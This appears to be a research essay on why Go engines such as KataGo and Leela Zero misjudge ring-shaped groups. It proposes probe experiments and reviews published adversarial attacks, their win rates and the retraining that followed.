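If convolutions cause the miscount, a network without them might avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer. After 563 GPU-days of training on its own games, the network played at the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. It still misjudged cyclic groups, and a retrained adversary could beat it by capturing them.

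It misjudged ring-shaped groups even on boards as small as 11 by 11. No two points on such a board are more than ten rows or columns apart, a distance that a plain convolutional network covers in five blocks, so lack of reach probably doesn't explain the errors. Following the ring correctly is harder than reaching across the board. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the weakness, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would overcome it. They suspect that self-play training causes it, because an engine that plays only against itself may never explore these positions.

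In response to the result, Wu emphasised the lack of data. Fights around a ring vary greatly with the size of the ring and its eye, the status of the group inside, how solidly the ring is connected, and whether it is racing against a group outside. A network learns a great deal about large groups from ordinary games, but he thinks too little of it carries over to rings, which are rare in self-play.

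The transformer result weakens Wu's original claim that convolutions lead a network towards simple message passing, but not the part of his explanation about rare positions. The result is still compatible with message passing, because attention can copy information between neighbouring stones just as a convolution does, and a transformer that combined partial counts from overlapping stretches of a ring would make the same error.

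Attention looks more useful in a hybrid network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares a network of ten residual blocks with ResTNet, which has seven residual and three transformer blocks. Both were trained on a million human games, then tested on 24 games with cyclic groups, where they predicted who would own each point at the end (1 for Black, −1 for White). The mean squared error was 2.58 for the residual network and 1.07 for ResTNet.

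On this scale, always answering 0 ("don't know") gives an error of 1 when every point belongs to one side. The residual network was therefore often confidently wrong, and ResTNet was about as far off as a network that always answered 0. Attention helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. Part of the gain may also come from removing a limit set by depth. A ten-block residual network can send a signal only 21 steps, too few to go all the way round a large ring, and the transformer blocks don't have that limit.

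The paper also shows three of ResTNet's attention maps for Go, chosen from the network's twelve attention heads. One highlights the white stones that stay alive until the end of the game. Because these maps are a selection, they illustrate what attention can do but don't show how ResTNet usually judges status.

### A probe experiment on closed and broken rings

Wu's hypothesis predicts what a probe should read at each block, which the published comparisons of activations and evaluations don't test. The experiment would go as follows:

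1. Train one probe per block for the number of liberties, and another for the number of eyes (none, one, or two or more), on ordinary games without large rings.
2. Build pairs of positions with a closed and a broken ring. Both should have the same number of liberties and eyes, the same status and the same best move. An enemy stone should fill the break, because a gap that the owner can close may still look like a ring to the network.
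3. Include rings of several sizes, each with one liberty or one eye at a known place.
4. Apply the trained probes to both boards at every block, without retraining them, at each stone separately.

The broken ring controls for unfamiliar boards. If the probe fails on both members of a pair, it is probably because large surrounded groups look unlike its training positions, or because the network counts poorly along any long chain. A network that counts correctly should show zero difference between the two readings.

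If the network uses message passing, the two readings should agree in the early blocks and separate once the signal has travelled halfway round the ring. The opening convolution detects each stone's own liberties. In a ring of n stones, the signal then needs n/2 steps, which takes n/4 blocks at two steps per block.

| Stones in the ring | First block at which the closed ring can read too high |
|---|---|
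| 16 | 4 |
| 24 | 6 |
| 32 | 8 |
| 40 | 10 |

Cutting corners could bring these forward slightly, and a real network may start later. The important prediction is that the network will misread larger rings at later blocks. The error should also appear first at the stone opposite the liberty and then spread towards the liberty from both sides, because the signal that takes the long way round reaches the stones next to the liberty last. A network that simply treats any large ring as strong would instead be more likely to misread every stone of the ring at about the same block.

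The probes could also read the closed ring correctly at every block while the network's final evaluation is wrong. The network would then be counting correctly, and the mistake would come from how later layers use the count. In that case, Wu is right that the loop triggers the error, but his proposed mechanism would be wrong.

Leela Zero is the better network for liberties, while KataGo is suitable for eyes or for rings with at least four liberties. It would also be useful to compare KataGo's 40-block versions from before and after the training on cyclic positions, since they have the same design. If that training taught the network to count liberties around rings, the later version's error should be smaller in the blocks where the error first appears. If the probes are still wrong on rings and only the final evaluation has improved, the network has learned to recognise a dangerous shape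 but still can't count its liberties.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment. Wang and colleagues compared activations on suitable pairs of boards but did not use probes, and the ResTNet study tested the network's final predictions on rings but not how those predictions develop from block to block.

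## Testing whether a probe predicts the engine's mistakes

A probe's misreading of a group is useful to players and developers only if the engine tends to make mistakes on the same group. Testing this requires positions with known answers, a rule for what counts as a mistake, and a probe reading for every position. Researchers have collected many positions on which Go engines fail, but they have rarely run probes on them.

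### What counts as a mistake

The correct answers, like the probe's labels, have to come from outside the engine, or its blind spots would never count as mistakes. Solvers and checked problem collections are better sources.

A position can also have more than one right move. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares the engine with a program that solves certain endgames exactly, and scores moves by two standards. The looser standard counts a move as right if it preserves the best result the player can still reach. The stricter one also requires it to be the most valuable move available. On 345 of the paper's positions, KataGo's strong network without search was right every time by the looser standard and 72.8% of the time by the stricter one. The stricter standard would have counted more than a quarter of these moves as mistakes, although all of them preserved the best result.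 The looser standard is the sensible one for life-and-death problems.

The researcher should record mistakes separately for the network alone, which plays the move with the highest policy probability, and for the engine at a stated number of visits. A probe reads only the network, so it should predict the network's mistakes better than the engine's. If it predicts the network's mistakes but not the engine's, search is correcting the errors that the probe detects. KataGo's choice of move can also vary between runs, so Husna and Müller ran every test five times and averaged the results.

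It also matters when the probe's reading changes, because a group is often lost many moves before the engine's evaluation drops. The mistake is the last move at which the player could still have saved the group. Suppose the mistake is move 180, and the evaluation collapses at move 229, one move before the opponent captures the group. A probe whose reading changes at move 200 is 29 moves ahead of the evaluation but 20 moves too late to save the group.

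### Four possible outcomes

For each position, the probe's reading is right or wrong, and so is the move.

| Probe | Move | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The network misread the status and played accordingly | Correct the reading by patching and see whether the move improves |
| Right | Wrong | The network encodes the status but doesn't use it, or the mistake is about something else | Swap the probe's reading and see whether the move changes |
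| Wrong | Right | The probe is faulty, search corrected the network, or the move was lucky | Try other blocks, compare the move with and without search, and count how many moves were right |
| Right | Right | The network probably reads the status and uses it, though luck is possible here as well | Prefer problems with a single right move |

A network can lose a game even when it classifies life-and-death status correctly. Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too soon. The adversary still had stones inside KataGo's territory, which human players would treat as dead and remove. KataGo was playing under computer rules, which leave such stones on the board when both sides pass, so it scored nothing for that territory. A status probe would probably have correctly classified those stones as dead, because the mistake was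 about when to pass.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher runs an engine on 1,000 solved problems. The engine errs on 100, the probe misreads the status in 80, and 50 problems are in both sets.

| | Engine wrong | Engine right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe misreads the status | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Probe reads it correctly | 50 | 870 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

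The probe's precision is 50/80 = 62.5%, and its recall is 50/100 = 50%. The engine errs on 62.5% of the problems the probe misreads, 6.25 times its 10% error rate on all problems. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 8 problems would be in both sets instead of 50. With 80 misread problems, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 73%.

The probe is right in half of the engine's mistakes, 50 in all. The researcher should check these first for causes unrelated to status, such as a ko threat played in the wrong order, and then for signs that the network encodes the correct status but does not use it.

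Difficulty alone can produce much of the overlap. Suppose 200 of the problems involve large groups, and that the engine errs on 80 of these and the probe misreads 60. On the other 800, each goes wrong 20 times. Even if the two were unrelated within each set, the expected overlap would be

200 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 800 × 0.025 × 0.025 = 24.5

or about three times the 8 problems expected without the difference in difficulty. The observed 50 is still well above this, so the probe would be detecting more than size. A researcher should make the same comparison for other sources of difficulty, including the number of right moves and the presence of a ko.

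Precision also depends on how common mistakes are. In the example, the probe misreads 50% of the problems on which the engine errs and 3.3% of the others. If the engine errs on a share r of positions, precision is

0.5r / (0.5r + 0.033(1 − r))

On a test set with equal numbers of mistakes and correct moves, the probe's precision is 94%. In ordinary games where 1% of positions contain a mistake, its precision is about 13%. A study that collects famous blunders and adds an equal number of normal positions will therefore make the probe look much more useful than it is in practice.

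The probe is also hard to use as a warning during a game. In testing, a solver supplies the correct answer, so the researcher can tell when the probe is wrong, but nobody has that answer during play. A warning has to rely on information available at the time, such as a probe probability close to 50% or a disagreement between the probe and the engine's own outputs. If both evaluate a doomed group as alive, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

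### Does the probe add anything to the engine's outputs?

KataGo already reports an expected result, a probability for each move and a predicted owner for each point. If these identify the risky positions as well as the probe does, there is no practical reason to train one. The comparison takes two models that predict whether the engine's move is wrong:

1. The first uses only the engine's outputs: the expected result, the highest move probability, the change in evaluation during search and the average predicted ownership over the group.
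2. The second uses the same outputs plus the probe's reading.
3. The researcher fits both on one set of games and compares their AUC on another.

If the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.81 (invented figures), the probe adds almost nothing.

On KataGo, a status probe on the last blocks will probably duplicate the ownership output. A probe on an earlier block is more useful, because the chess study by Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers can override a correct answer. If an early probe classifies a group as dead but the ownership output assigns it to its owner, the group's status is worth checking. Leela Zero has no ownership output, so a probe could add more there.

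Another alternative to the probe is to look for large disagreements between the engine and a second network, which doesn't require known correct answers. In the games that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary's estimate of the result changed slowly and was less confident than KataGo's, which sometimes swung wildly before settling on a loss. However, the adversary had trained on exactly these positions, and two ordinary engines may misjudge the same positions.

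### Positions that troubled Leela Zero

In his comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu linked to issue 877 in Leela Zero's GitHub repository. The issue contains positions where the network misses that a large group is in atari, or would be after a certain move. These are good test cases for an atari probe.

If the engine's mistake involves a group already in atari, the researcher can read the probe on the current position. When the group would be in atari only after a move, the researcher should play that move and run the network again. If the probe is right on the new position, that would suggest the network can count the liberties once the stone is there but doesn't anticipate the count when choosing a move. The problem is more likely the counting if the probe is wrong on the new position too.

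The forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* describes a related failure. In a handicap game against another program, PhoenixGo, Leela Zero's network 203 estimated its chance of winning as high as 90% while missing the danger of filling its own liberty. The engine still missed it when the user raised the search to 10,000 playouts. The danger came from a sequence of forced replies, so this position tests fighting liberties more than literal ones.

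Both sources contain only failures that users noticed and reported. They can show whether a probe errs on the same positions as the network, but not how often either one errs in ordinary play.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Husna and Müller provide a fixed set of problems with a proven answer for each, which the bug reports lack. They started with 22 endgame problems from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. Most of each board is settled, and a few small areas remain to be played. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake loses the game.

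They modified each problem so that safe stones clearly separate the remaining areas. The solver can then analyse each area alone and combine the results. They generated two larger sets by following perfect play from nine of the modified problems and by taking smaller pieces of another.

The experiment used two KataGo networks, a strong one with 18 blocks and a weak one with 6. The table shows the share of moves that were correct under the looser standard.

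| Problem set | Positions | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Perfect play | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| Smaller pieces | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The larger sets are easier partly because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the original and modified problems have only one or two. A right move in the larger sets is therefore much more likely to be luck.

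More search didn't always help. Husna and Müller doubled the visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network's success rate rose steadily, but only to about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. On one modified problem, the engine settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It estimated a high chance of winning for both moves, so it couldn't distinguish them. On another problem, which has only one winning move, nearly all search after 25,600 visits went to a losing move. Whether the engine gets a problem wrong can therefore depend on when the search stops, so researchers should report results at several numbers of visits.

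Husna and Müller also had KataGo, using the strong network and 500 visits per move, play on against the solver. It preserved the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-play positions. It erred mostly in long corridors of similar value, where the network hadn't learned which move was worth slightly more and often chose a simple capture instead.

In these problems, KataGo misjudges the size of endgame moves, not which groups live. The problems rely on stones that are safe by construction, so a status probe should classify nearly all of them correctly without predicting where KataGo errs. The set is therefore a useful control. If a status probe seems to predict mistakes here too, it is probably detecting how complicated a position looks. The set would be a fairer test of a probe for another concept, such as the value of the next move in each area.

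### Losing a ring while sure of winning

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that causes KataGo to make mistakes that clearly involve life and death. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and was trained only on its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is estimated to be well above the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

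KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the adversary captured the ring. The page *Adversarial policies in Go* adds that it can remain confident many moves after it has irreversibly lost. Wang and colleagues scored these predictions with a standard error measure,

error = −ln(probability given to the actual result)

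A predicted win probability of 50% has an error of 0.69, while a prediction of 99% has an error of 4.6 if the player loses. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's average error was well above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

KataGo's expected result is therefore useless as a warning in these games, so they are a good test of whether a probe does better. For each game, the researcher would find the last position in which KataGo could have saved the ring and check the probe's output there and in the moves before. Solvers can't handle groups this large, but a strong human can usually identify that position because people find these fights easy.

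The failure also occurs in other engines and against human opponents. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Positions for probing Leela Zero on rings could therefore come from games a person plays against it.

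### Retraining and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developers responded in mid-December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found new versions of the attack.

This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this contest with later networks, and their team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, gives the figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

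| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original, on rings | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Original, on rings | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | Same adversary after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Same adversary after more training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New, on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New, on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
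| December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Newer, on larger and longer rings | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, by contrast, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one in return. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's input even marks the moves that this rule forbids. Before the gift, the group really is dead under best play, so a status probe would be right and KataGo would still make the mistake. Search makes the attack harder for people to carry out. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a person reproduced it when KataGo used one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

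Tseng and colleagues also tried a stronger form of retraining. Starting from the 2022 network, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each adversary from its training.

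The final adversary still won 42% of its games against the final network at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately from an early checkpoint, won 81% at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute spent on the network it was attacking. It won only 4% against deeper search at 4,096 visits. Both adversaries still captured rings, but mainly changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player.

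These networks would provide a clear test of whether misreading status causes the losses. If it does, a probe on the final network should read the status of rings from earlier rounds correctly and misread rings from the newest attack. If the probe reads both correctly, retraining has left a problem in how the network uses the status. If it misreads both, the network has probably learned to avoid the earlier rings without judging them better.

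The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, published in 2025, tested its own smaller networks. No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against KataGo's later networks, including its transformers. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was vulnerable, which suggests that switching to a transformer won't be enough by itself, but KataGo's transformers have also had more training on rings.

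### Behavioural tests in Hex

The closest published precedent for such a study is in Hex, where Lovering and colleagues tested whether an AlphaZero-style network encodes nine concepts and, separately, whether it uses them to win. The simplest concept is the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect the pieces. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other.

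For each concept, they built 100 boards as follows:

1. Place the pattern at a random position on an empty board.
2. Connect it to the player's edges, so that completing the pattern wins the game.
3. Give the opponent a nearly finished chain, so that failing to complete it loses.
4. Add as few random pieces as are needed to make the position legal.
5. Play the opponent's forcing move and check whether the network gives the expected reply.

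By the end of training, the network used all the concepts that help connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them, and still wasted moves in a quarter of those tests. The probes also scored lower on dead cells than on the connecting patterns, so at the level of whole concepts, weaker encoding went with weaker play.

More surprisingly, the engine with search began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes improved. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the engine first discovers the concepts through search, and that the network learns them later as it trains to imitate the search. For part of training, the engine would therefore often have been right when the probe was wrong, even if the probe was not faulty and the move was not lucky.

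Lovering and colleagues say they did not show that misrecognising a concept on a particular board leads to misusing it there. They ran their probes and behavioural tests on separate sets of boards, so the results can be compared only on average, not board by board.

A Go version could close this gap by using the same boards for both. In the three-point corner from the first section, Black has to play B1 to live, and the researcher can arrange the rest of the board so that the corner decides the game. The four-point corner can serve as a control because Black is already alive there, so a move inside it is wasted, like filling a dead cell in Hex. For each board, the researcher would record the probe's reading, the network's move and the engine's move at several numbers of visits.

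### What the attacks can stand in for

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a Go study that compares a probe's errors with an engine's errors position by position. The closest work is *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, which measured how well two networks judged rings and how often they lost to the adversary.

The researchers started games from 24 positions with a ring and played each one 30 times, or 720 games per network. The plain residual network, which had the larger ownership error on these rings, lost to the attack in 70.4% of games, and the network with transformer blocks lost in 23.9%. This is consistent with misjudged status causing the losses, but there are only two networks, and they differ in other ways that affect play. The researchers also measured judgement with an output head that predicts ownership, not a probe on the inner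 layers.

The attacks can replace part of the missing study. They supply many positions in which an engine loses a group it had rated as safe, along with several versions of KataGo that differ in how vulnerable they are. Wu's broken rings, which he described in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, are similar positions that the engine judges correctly. The attacks can't show how often a probe would raise a false alarm in normal games, because an opponent chose the positions to make the engine fail. They also provide little evidence about the mistakes KataGo makes against ordinary opponents, few of which involve large rings.

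A first test could use the data behind the ResTNet comparison with little extra work. Each of the 24 starting positions has an ownership error and a number of losses out of 30, so a researcher could check whether a network loses most often from the positions it misjudges most. With 24 positions, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. The researcher could then train a status probe on each block of the same networks and repeat the calculation to see whether the probe's errors predict losses better than the ownership output's errors do.
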